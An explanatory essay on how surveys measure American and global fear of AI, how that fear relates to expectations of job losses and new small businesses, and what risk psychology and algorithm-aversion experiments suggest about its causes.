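# Why the public fears AI, and how that fear relates to expectations of job loss and new small businesses

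## Two expectations about AI and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people normally do with their minds, such as recognizing speech, writing text or making decisions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public argument has been about generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other content on request. Two expectations about work recur in that argument. Many people expect job losses as employers use AI for work they now pay people to do. Some economists, company founders and AI companies expect AI to let far more people run their own businesses, because one person with a chatbot could handle the programming, advertising and customer emails that used to require a staff.

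Both expectations share the premise that AI reduces the human labor a piece of work needs, though one sounds pessimistic and the other optimistic. That reduction gives companies a reason to employ fewer people, and it gives someone with an idea but no money for staff a reason to start a business. Suppose a design agency lets four of its ten employees go, and one of the four opens a studio alone. Both expectations have then come true, because the town has one more business and three fewer people in work.

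New firms can also make up for lost jobs if they hire enough people. In *Prompted to Start*, the economists Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) describe established firms cutting back in the occupations where AI does the most, while startups hire in those same occupations. They add that if AI mainly replaces labor and opens no new markets, it could hurt the prospects of would-be founders as well as employees. So a person can consistently expect job losses, new small businesses or both.

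Researchers learn what the public expects and fears by asking people, and they learn about new businesses mostly from tax records. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread.

### Fear, concern and expectation

An expectation is a belief about what will happen, separate from how a person feels about it. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organization, asks whether AI will lead to more jobs or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Respondents can also answer that it will not make much difference or that they are not sure. A retired teacher might expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, while an investor in AI companies might expect the same thing and be delighted.

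Concern adds a negative feeling, which may be mild. Pew's best-known AI question asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share choosing "more concerned than excited" rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. But the question measures only which feeling is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified, and someone who feels both strongly answers "equally both."

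Fear is a stronger word, and few surveys use it. Chapman University in California does, in a yearly survey. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) reproduces the question, "How afraid are you of the following?" The list includes "Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce," and the answers range from "very afraid" to "not afraid."

Estimates of how many people fear AI depend heavily on which word is counted as fear. In spring 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to pick every word on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of the respondents, 47% picked "concerned" and 23% picked "scared." A headline that reported concern as fear would roughly double the share of people said to be frightened.

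The answer options also affect the results. Roser (2026) pointed out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that many people choose a middle option when a survey includes one, which shrinks the shares at both ends. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks about excitement and concern in separate questions, so a respondent can report a lot of both. Wording can also change within a single pollster's trend. In 2021, Pew Research Center asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition, which it later dropped.

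Worry about oneself is also distinct from worry about everyone else, and Quinnipiac's poll asks about both. It asks whether advances in AI will probably reduce, increase or not much change "the number of job opportunities for people." It also asks workers, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?"

Subtracting one result from the other doesn't reliably show the difference between societal and personal worry, because the questions also differ in other ways. The societal question is for all adults and is about what they predict, while the personal question is only for employed people and is about what they feel. YouGov's questions are easier to compare. It asks whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative, then asks the same about the effects on "your own life," with identical answer choices. Older questions also need care because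 they can cover more than AI. Gallup (2023) has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that their job will become obsolete "because of technology," which includes AI but also a new machine on the factory floor.

### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a nearly complete list of the population. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew mails invitations to addresses drawn at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult whose birthday comes next.

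Pew selects people at random, but most don't reply. Its recruitment surveys were answered by 12% of people, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active by June 2026, and 86% of the active members it approached that month completed the survey. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew compensates by weighting, which means it counts some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party and other traits. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits Pew measures, but it can do little if people who answer surveys feel differently about AI from people of the same age, education and party who don't.

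Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually online. Gallup warns that such panels leave out people without internet access. Pollsters also weight these samples, but they have to do so without knowing each person's chance of taking part, which OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls "unknown (and unknowable)." The results can be badly wrong. Roser gives the example of a question about whether the Holocaust is a myth. In an opt-in poll, 20% of American adults under 30 said it was, compared with 3% on Pew's own random panel.

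The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a percentage near 50, with the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is roughly

margin (in points) = (98 / √n) × √d

where n is the number of respondents and d is the "design effect," a number that stands for the precision lost to weighting and to the way the pollster drew the sample. The Chapman survey had 1,015 respondents and a design effect of 1.35, which gives 3.1 × 1.16, or 3.6 points, the figure Rapoport and colleagues report. In about 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way, the result would fall within 3.6 points of the true value.

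Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Quinnipiac's margin is 3.3 points for all 1,397 adults and 4.3 for the 800 with jobs, so its figure for personal job worry is less precise than its figure for the societal question. A change between two separate surveys is also less precise than either survey's figure. If each survey has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference is about 2.5 (the square root of 1.8² + 1.8²), so a two-point rise from one year to the next could easily be due to chance.

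A poll's margin of error doesn't account for badly worded questions or people missing from the sample. In an opt-in poll, the "plus or minus" figure also means something different. Pew Research Center explains that it comes from a model of what other samples might have looked like, because there was no random draw to calculate it from. AAPOR (2023), the American pollsters' association, describes one such figure, the "credibility interval," and cautions that its assumptions may be difficult to check.

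### What counts as a new business

"Small business" has no single meaning. The definitions behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics*, the main early record of new American businesses, set no size limit. They distinguish businesses that pay wages from those that don't.

The Census Bureau counts business applications using requests for employer identification numbers, the nine-digit tax numbers issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It leaves out requests that have little to do with starting a business, such as those for estates and trusts. A business that wants to hire needs a number to file payroll taxes, but Bena and colleagues note that new partnerships and incorporated businesses must apply for one even if they employ nobody. Self-employed people, they add, often apply so they can open a business bank account or deal with other companies.

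The bureau labels an application "high-propensity," or likely-employer, if it comes from a corporation, mentions hiring, gives a date for the first wages, or falls in an industry where new businesses often hire, such as restaurants. For December 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) counted 497,046 applications. Of these, 154,338 (31%) were likely-employer applications, including 36,806 (7% of all applications) that gave a date for the first wages.

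A business application is a tax form, and the person who files it may have no customers or may give up the following week. A record number of applications therefore may not mean a record number of working businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau records a "business formation" only when an applicant first owes payroll tax. It checks for this over the next four or eight quarters, so the true figure for any month arrives a year or two late.

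To fill the gap, the bureau publishes projections. It uses the details on each form to estimate how likely the applicant is to hire, then adds up the probabilities, so 100 applications with a 10% chance each count as ten projected formations. This works as long as new applicants behave like past ones, but they may not. The bureau noticed a spike in corporations applying to sell goods over the internet, found that such applicants had seldom gone on to hire, and removed them from the likely-employer series in February 2026. If AI helps people set up companies that look like employers on paper but never need employees, the same problem could arise with other kinds of applicants.

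A nonemployer business has no paid employees and is usually one self-employed person, such as a freelance translator. It can have customers and a decent income, but it never counts as a "formation" because it never runs a payroll. If the owner doesn't need a tax number, it doesn't appear among the applications either. This makes it harder to measure whether AI lets people work for themselves, since the businesses that AI is supposed to make possible often have no staff.

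An employer firm is a firm with staff. The bureau counts everything under common ownership as one firm, so a chain of fifty cafés counts once, as does a single café with one waiter. A rise in the number of firms is therefore not enough to determine how many people have work.

### AI exposure and the comparison of industries

To find out whether AI has anything to do with a change in jobs or in new businesses, researchers need to know where AI is likely to matter. They use a measure called exposure: the share of the tasks in a job or industry that AI can do, or that people already use it for. Some exposure scores come from experts judging what AI could do. Bena and colleagues start from use instead, with an index that the AI company Anthropic built from millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. They take scores for about 19,000 tasks, combine them into scores for 923 occupations,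 and average those across each industry according to how many people work in each occupation:

industry exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the industry's workers × occupation's exposure)

As a hypothetical example, if 60% of an industry's workers are in an occupation that scores 50 and 40% are in one that scores 10, the industry scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34.

Claude's users are mostly early adopters, so the index might reflect their habits rather than those of the wider economy. Still, it ranks industries in much the same order as two older measures, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.8. The greater risk is that readers will take "exposed" to mean "endangered." A task gets a high score whether AI replaces the person doing it or helps that person do more, so readers can take the same score as a sign of layoffs or of an opening for a new firm.

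Once industries have exposure scores, researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed after an event that affected one of them more. Here the event is the arrival of generative AI in the second half of 2022, and the groups are industries with high and low exposure. The numbers below are invented.

| New firms per month | Before | After | Change |
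|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure industries | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Low-exposure industries | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The high-exposure industries gained 40 firms, but the low-exposure industries also gained 20, presumably for reasons such as a good economy that had little to do with AI. The method subtracts that growth, which leaves 40 − 20 = 20 extra firms to credit to AI.

The answer depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown by the same amount without AI. If software companies had laid off many programmers in the same months for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of those programmers had started firms, a researcher would wrongly credit AI with those businesses.

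The method also compares growth between two groups, so it does not measure AI's effect on the total number of firms. Suppose that without AI each group would have gained 30 firms, ending at 130 and 110, and that AI only led ten founders to choose a high-exposure industry over a low-exposure one. The groups would then end at 140 and 100, as in the table. The method would again give an effect of 20, although the total would have been 240 even without AI.

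## How many people are worried about AI

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center has asked random samples about this six times since 2021, and nearly all the change happened between two of those surveys. The percentages in the table come from McClain and Park, and the survey dates come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

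| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose 14 percentage points in less than eight months, starting about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell 5.

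Pew's change of wording after 2021 can't explain the jump, because the surveys on either side of it used identical wording. The 2021 question opened with a definition that gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples, which sounds less threatening than a machine that writes essays, but the result hardly changed when Pew dropped the definition in 2022. The comparison between 2021 and 2026 is a little less secure, because a real change of opinion during 2022 could have hidden an effect of the new wording.

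Since 2023 the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and chance alone could produce differences that small.

The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, a statistically significant increase. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs.

Concern has stayed level since 2023 while more people have come to expect job losses, perhaps because many of the newly pessimistic were already concerned about AI for other reasons. Worry may also have deepened among people who were already concerned. Pew's question doesn't measure that, so the level figures are weak evidence that worry has stopped growing. A more recent poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI instead. According to Scripps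 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast." That group could include people who like AI but would prefer it to arrive more slowly.

### How a middle answer changes the result

Other pollsters word their questions differently. Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026, all of which used probability samples.

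| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% positive, with a middle answer on offer |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive |
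| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, by nearly six to one in Pew's but only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, which asks whether AI will do more harm or more good.

Pew and Quinnipiac found similar shares of people with a negative view of AI, at 52% and 55%, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of its respondents chose. If Pew had removed that answer and those people had split in the same proportions as everyone who picked a side, about 84% would have been concerned and 14% excited.

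Quinnipiac's result was very different. Pew's numbers would match it if, of the 37 percentage points who were equally concerned and excited, 25 moved to the positive side, 3 to the negative side and 9 to no opinion. Many of the people in Pew's middle group may therefore expect AI to do more good than harm, since people can worry about something and still expect to benefit from it. This is only a guess, because the two pollsters interviewed different people three months apart and asked about different things.

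People in the middle group, who are equally concerned and excited, can be counted on either side. From the same Pew survey, headline writers could accurately report that 89% of Americans are at least as concerned as they are excited, or that 46% are at least as excited as they are concerned. Roughly half the public leans negative whether or not a survey offers a middle answer, but the claim that hardly anyone is positive depends on offering one.

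### Age and party

Although the overall level has barely moved since 2023, opinion has shifted considerably within age groups. These are the percentages who told Pew they were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2021, but a majority of them are now mainly concerned about AI. The share who are mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. McClain and Park point out that for Americans over 30, the rise in concern came mostly in the first two years. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has since dropped by 12 points, almost as much as it rose among the young, so the two changes have roughly cancelled out in the national figure. The older group's concern fell in each of the three years, so the drop is unlikely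 to be due to chance.

The under-30 group also changes as people age. Nearly two-fifths of those who were 18 to 29 in late 2021 had turned 30 by June 2026, and people who had been teenagers took their places. But the newcomers can't account for the whole increase, so many young adults must have changed their minds. If those who stayed in the group had remained 31% concerned, more than 90% of the newcomers would need to be concerned to bring the total to 55%.

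Young people have also become gloomier about jobs. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2026, 73% did, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. Among those 65 and over, most of whom no longer depend on a wage, 63% expect fewer jobs.

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. By June 2025 the parties were about level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In the Pew figures that Roser cites for a year later, concern had risen to 56% among Democrats but was almost unchanged among Republicans, at 49%.

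The partisan gap is much wider in an opt-in poll from September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks "very serious". The panel may partly explain the wider gap, but so may the question, which asks how serious the risks are. If worried Democrats are more worried than worried Republicans, YouGov's question would capture that and Pew's would not.

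Views of the government have also shifted. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers a February survey in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Americans tend to trust the federal government less when the other party holds the presidency, so Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may explain this shift as much as anything about AI does.

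### AI compared with other fears

People who tell a pollster that they worry about AI may rarely think about it. Chapman University gives a sense of proportion by asking Americans about many fears at once and ranking each fear by the share who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid."

In the 2026 ranking, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials, who come first every year, and another world war. AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) notes that AI had never been in the top ten before. AI hurting the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which came 18th. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25.

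The new ranking makes the fear look more sudden than it was. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) alphabetically lists every fear in the previous year's survey, and its only entry under "Artificial Intelligence" is AI replacing people in the workforce. Fears about AI's effects on politics and the economy were not listed there, so they could hardly have made that year's top ten.

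Ranks also make small differences look large. In Chapman University's 2025 results, corrupt officials ranked first at 69.1%, but only about six points separated second place (58.9%) from tenth (52.7%). AI replacing people in the workforce, at 49.2%, was 3.5 points below tenth. When percentages are this close, a modest change in opinion can move an item many places.

Still, the AI items can be compared with each other, because the same people rated all of them. More Americans said they were afraid of what AI might do to politics and the economy than of AI replacing people at work. In a survey of 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic, job loss ranked first. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a person who says AI will hurt the economy may well be thinking of unemployment.

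Some people also worry about far worse outcomes. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems fair, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. The question itself raises the idea of human extinction, so some respondents may have been considering it for the first time.

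### Why concern is lower in some countries

Americans are among the world's most worried about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

Concern grew in some of the 37 countries in a larger Pew survey (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). A median of 37% were mainly concerned, and 41% were equally concerned and excited (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The smaller survey covered a different set of countries, so the three-point difference in median concern is not evidence of a worldwide rise.

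In the 2026 survey, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 9% expected more, while 25% were not sure. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, with 76% in each country expecting fewer jobs, followed by Americans at 71%. South Korea had been the least concerned country in Pew's survey a year earlier. Unless opinion there changed drastically, many South Koreans expect AI to eliminate jobs but are not especially worried about AI overall.

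Income is the most obvious explanation for the differences between countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. An accountant has more reason to fear a chatbot than a farmer or street vendor does, and TechSpot suggests that the difference between countries reflects fears about white-collar work, which is more common in rich countries.

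Some of the difference comes from people being unsure. Within many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people more often say they don't know. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people answered "not sure" than "fewer jobs." As people in these countries hear more about AI, some may become as pessimistic as Americans.

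However, uncertainty can't explain why Nigerians are more hopeful about jobs than Americans. In Nigeria, 27% expect more jobs and 26% expect fewer. Among people who expect the number of jobs to change, about half of Nigerians expect fewer, compared with 93% of Americans.

Income also doesn't explain the results in several other countries. Israel is rich, yet it was the only one of the 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Gen Z (people born from roughly the late 1990s on) in both the United States and India call the dangers of AI "very serious," as do 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, but only 13% in China. GlobeScan asked only about dangers, while Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so a young Indian could take the dangers as seriously as a young American and still be more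 excited about AI.

Hopes of economic growth may explain why some countries are more positive about AI than others. In a June 2026 poll of 15 countries by the research firm Public First, covered by GZERO Media, Americans and Canadians were the most negative. People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were more positive and linked AI to hopes of growth. The polling company Ipsos (2026) likewise found that excitement about AI in a country correlates strongly with the belief that AI will improve that country's economy. Its analysts divide countries into those protecting the status quo and those that want to change it. They also observe that some of the countries most worried about environmental collapse, such as Indonesia and South Africa, are especially willing to think AI's progress outweighs its harms, so people there are not simply less anxious in general.

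I find this persuasive as a description, but it is weaker as an explanation.

People who like AI for any reason will tend to say it will help the economy, so the correlation could reflect causation in either direction. The Brazilian result also depends on the question asked. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI.

People may also worry less about AI if they trust their government to regulate it well. In the 25-country survey, Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Only 44% of Americans did, and 22% of Greeks, who were among the most concerned. But in June 2025, Pew found that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI, although they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. Low trust therefore doesn't automatically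 make people more concerned. It may take time to have an effect, since Democrats became more concerned over the following year.

The direction of change is also uncertain outside the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, uses Ipsos surveys from 2022 to 2025 and finds that optimism rose, though unevenly across countries. But Ipsos asks whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and people can come to appreciate the products while growing more uneasy about where the technology is going.

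### The strength and causes of the fear

Most survey questions about AI reveal little about how strongly people feel. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public opinion research using a database of about 1,800 survey questions. The vast majority measured what people believe about AI, and far fewer measured emotions or behavior.

Fewer people express concern about AI when the poll wording is stronger. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited, but 38% are "very concerned" about human survival, 23% picked "scared" from YouGov's list of feelings, and 17% told Ipsos that AI is "extremely bad" for society. These figures come from different questions and samples, so they don't form a single scale, but they make it doubtful that half the country is frightened in the ordinary sense. None of the questions measures how often people think about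 AI, or whether worry has led them to change jobs, vote differently or lose sleep.

Causes are even harder to establish. The timing of the 2023 jump suggests that ChatGPT contributed, but several things happened in those months: millions of people tried chatbots, news coverage multiplied, and prominent researchers warned in public that AI could be dangerous. Any of these could have raised concern, and a yearly percentage can't separate their effects. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or show randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers afterward.

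Comparisons between groups have a similar problem. Marketplace reports that in Chapman's survey, people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but its correspondent couldn't tell whether use had reassured them or whether optimists were more likely to use AI. Between countries, the pattern is reversed. Tech Brew (2025) described a United Nations survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, in which people in richer countries used AI more, but those in the richest countries seemed to trust it less. A country where many people use AI can therefore still be worried about it, even if its heaviest users worry the least.

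## How psychology and culture shape fear of AI

Nobody can look up the chance that AI will take a particular person's job. Insurers can estimate the risk of driving from police records of crashes among millions of drivers, but no comparable record exists for AI, and experts disagree about its future effects. People still form opinions about the risk, and psychologists have studied how they do this for other technologies since the 1970s. Much of what they learned applies to AI.

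### Judging a risk without numbers

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic summarized experiments in which ordinary people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. Their ratings fell into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that people felt unable to control, that could kill many at once, or that harmed people who got none of the benefits. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. People especially wanted strict regulation of the hazards they dreaded. The number of deaths mattered much less to the public than to experts, who ranked nuclear power 20th out of 30 risks, while college students ranked it first.

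The research suggests a rough sequence. When people hear about a technology, its name brings up images and a good or bad feeling. Since they can't work out the odds, they judge the risk by that feeling. A single feeling behind both judgments would explain why people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits, even though many dangerous things are useful. Other people then influence these judgments. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. Part of its explanation is that people learn about most hazards from news reports and from each other, and a story can make a hazard seem larger or smaller as it spreads. One death caused by a driverless car gets more coverage than a thousand ordinary crashes, because people take it as a sign of what all driverless cars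 might do.

AI has many of the qualities that made people dread nuclear power. People can decide whether to use a chatbot, but they have little say over whether their bank or employer uses one. The harm is often hard to see, since a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and a company that stops hiring trainees doesn't announce it. The gains and losses may also go to different people. For example, an employer who replaces a bookkeeper with AI saves the wage that the bookkeeper loses. AI is familiar in some ways but not others, since many people use it every day without any idea how it works, and using it may make them less worried.

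Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied Slovic's method to AI. They asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do within ten years, such as raising living standards or creating jobs. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Across the 71 statements, two of the ratings predicted the overall value almost perfectly:

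value = 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

The ratings are all in standard deviations, so their effects can be compared. An increase in perceived benefit raised a statement's value about 1.4 times as much as an equal increase in perceived risk lowered it. The perceived likelihood of the outcome had no significant effect. Some of the link between benefit and value is unavoidable, because anyone who calls something useful will probably also call it good. But the result suggests that people can dislike a use of AI because they see no benefit to themselves, even if they think it is fairly safe.

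### Why people resist AI tools

Researchers have also studied why people turn down AI tools that would help them. De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) sorted the reasons into five barriers in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*. Haslam (2023), one of the researchers, explained the barriers and ways to lower each one for a general audience in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*.

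| Barrier | What people object to | What may reduce the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | They can't see how the AI reaches its answer | A clear explanation, but not one so simple that the AI seems unequal to the task |
| Emotionless | They doubt it can do work that seems to need feeling, such as giving dating advice | A human-like name or face, or a more objective description of the task |
| Rigid | They think it can't learn or adapt to them | Evidence that it learns, or just the phrase "machine learning" in place of "algorithm" |
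| Autonomous | It acts without them, which threatens their sense of control and safety | Predictable behavior, and a human who can step in |
| Not human | It doesn't belong to their species | Little, though it may help if they see the AI as conscious |

Not being human can also be an advantage for AI. Haslam mentions research in which people seeking medication for a sexually transmitted disease preferred dealing with AI because they thought it would judge them less.

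The account assumes that the tool is beneficial and that resistance is a problem to solve. That is reasonable for a patient who refuses an accurate diagnosis, but less so for a translator who refuses to use AI because it may end her career, since she may understand the tool well. Two of the barriers, rigidity and coldness, also seem to describe older software. Chatbots have become far more flexible and better at sounding sympathetic since 2023, yet Americans' concern about AI has hardly changed, so these barriers probably explain little of it.

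In the best-known experiment on autonomy, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people, mostly students, predicted the percentile ranks (0 to 100) of 20 real high school seniors on a math test, using nine facts about each senior. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could get help from a simple statistical model built on data from thousands of students, and the researchers told them truthfully that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

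The researchers assigned the participants to four groups. People in one group had to rely entirely on either the model or themselves, and only 32% chose the model. In another group, those who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. A third group could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. The last group saw the model's forecasts and used them as they liked. The people who could not change the forecasts did worst and earned the least, because so many of them had turned the model down.

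A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control was enough. When participants couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by 10 percentiles, 71% with 5 percentiles and 68% with 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely improve a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it.

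Newer tests mostly support this. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a similar experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. People were again more willing to use a model they could adjust, but the charts made no significant difference. This counts slightly against opacity as an explanation, but only 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, a conference poster, reported that letting people customize a decision aid did not make them trust it more. They measured trust rather than choices, so both results could be right. People may choose a tool they can adjust without trusting it more.

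Other researchers doubt that people avoid algorithms by default. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), 841 people chose between human and automated decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. They weighed how much say they would keep against how good the outcome would be, and the balance differed between the two kinds of decision.

Public support for automating whole occupations depends heavily on how well AI performs. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults about a total of 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of them with the AI available at the time. When the researchers asked people to imagine AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human, the figure rose to 58%. People still opposed using AI in a small group of occupations,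 including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because they thought it morally wrong however well the AI worked.

Fear of AI may not fall as acceptance grows. A bookkeeper's job is safer while customers insist on a human. If customers would happily switch to a better and cheaper machine, each improvement in AI makes them more comfortable with it and gives the bookkeeper more reason to worry.

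### Losing control

People mean different things by control when they argue about AI. A patient may want to overrule a computer's diagnosis, a worker may want a say in how her employer uses AI, and a voter may want to be sure that humans can still switch off the most powerful systems. The forecasting experiments concern only the power to change a single answer, but they show that control matters separately from expected harm, because the model was equally accurate in every group.

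The evidence on the other kinds of control comes from surveys. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's post for the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that American voters lean toward economic disruption when asked whether they worry more about it or about AI escaping human control. The pollster argues that the two worries go together for workers. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was moving power from workers to employers. Among business leaders, 86% agreed that owning and controlling the AI systems they use should be a priority. The post doesn't report sample sizes for these figures, so they deserve less weight than Pew's or Quinnipiac's.

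A business owner who adopts AI can decide what it does and stop using it at any time, which an employee usually can't do. The same tool could therefore frighten the employee more, even if both expect it to work equally well.

PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* covers a study of two cultures, one of them British, in which people who felt largely in charge of their own lives viewed AI more positively. The researchers suggest that this feeling makes people comfortable with new tools. But people with savings and secure jobs probably feel more in charge, and they also have less to lose if AI disrupts the job market. MIT's *How we really judge AI*, which covers a review of many earlier studies, reports that people also think better of AI in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the review's researchers, thinks that people who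 worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it.

### What people expect of a doctor or a judge

People often begin to resist a tool after seeing it make a mistake, but fear usually comes before any such experience. Few people, for example, have ever encountered an AI judge. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, proposed that people compare what a job demands with what they think AI could offer, and are more afraid when AI falls short.

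The researchers surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then rated how much of each trait AI could ever have, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job. If someone thought a doctor's sincerity should be 90 and AI could reach only 60, AI failed on that trait. If the same person wanted an intelligence of 85 and thought AI could reach 95, AI passed. The number of passes, from 0 to 8, was the person's match score for that job.

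People with higher match scores were less afraid, as predicted, but only slightly. Each extra pass was associated with a drop of about one point on the 100-point fear scale, and the match score explained just 0.4% of the variation in fear between individual answers. It explained about 40% of the variation in average fear across the 120 combinations of country and job. A higher figure is expected for averages, because averaging over 500 people removes a lot of individual noise. Much of the 40% also arises because some jobs worry people nearly everywhere. Adjusting for this lowered the figure to about 15%.

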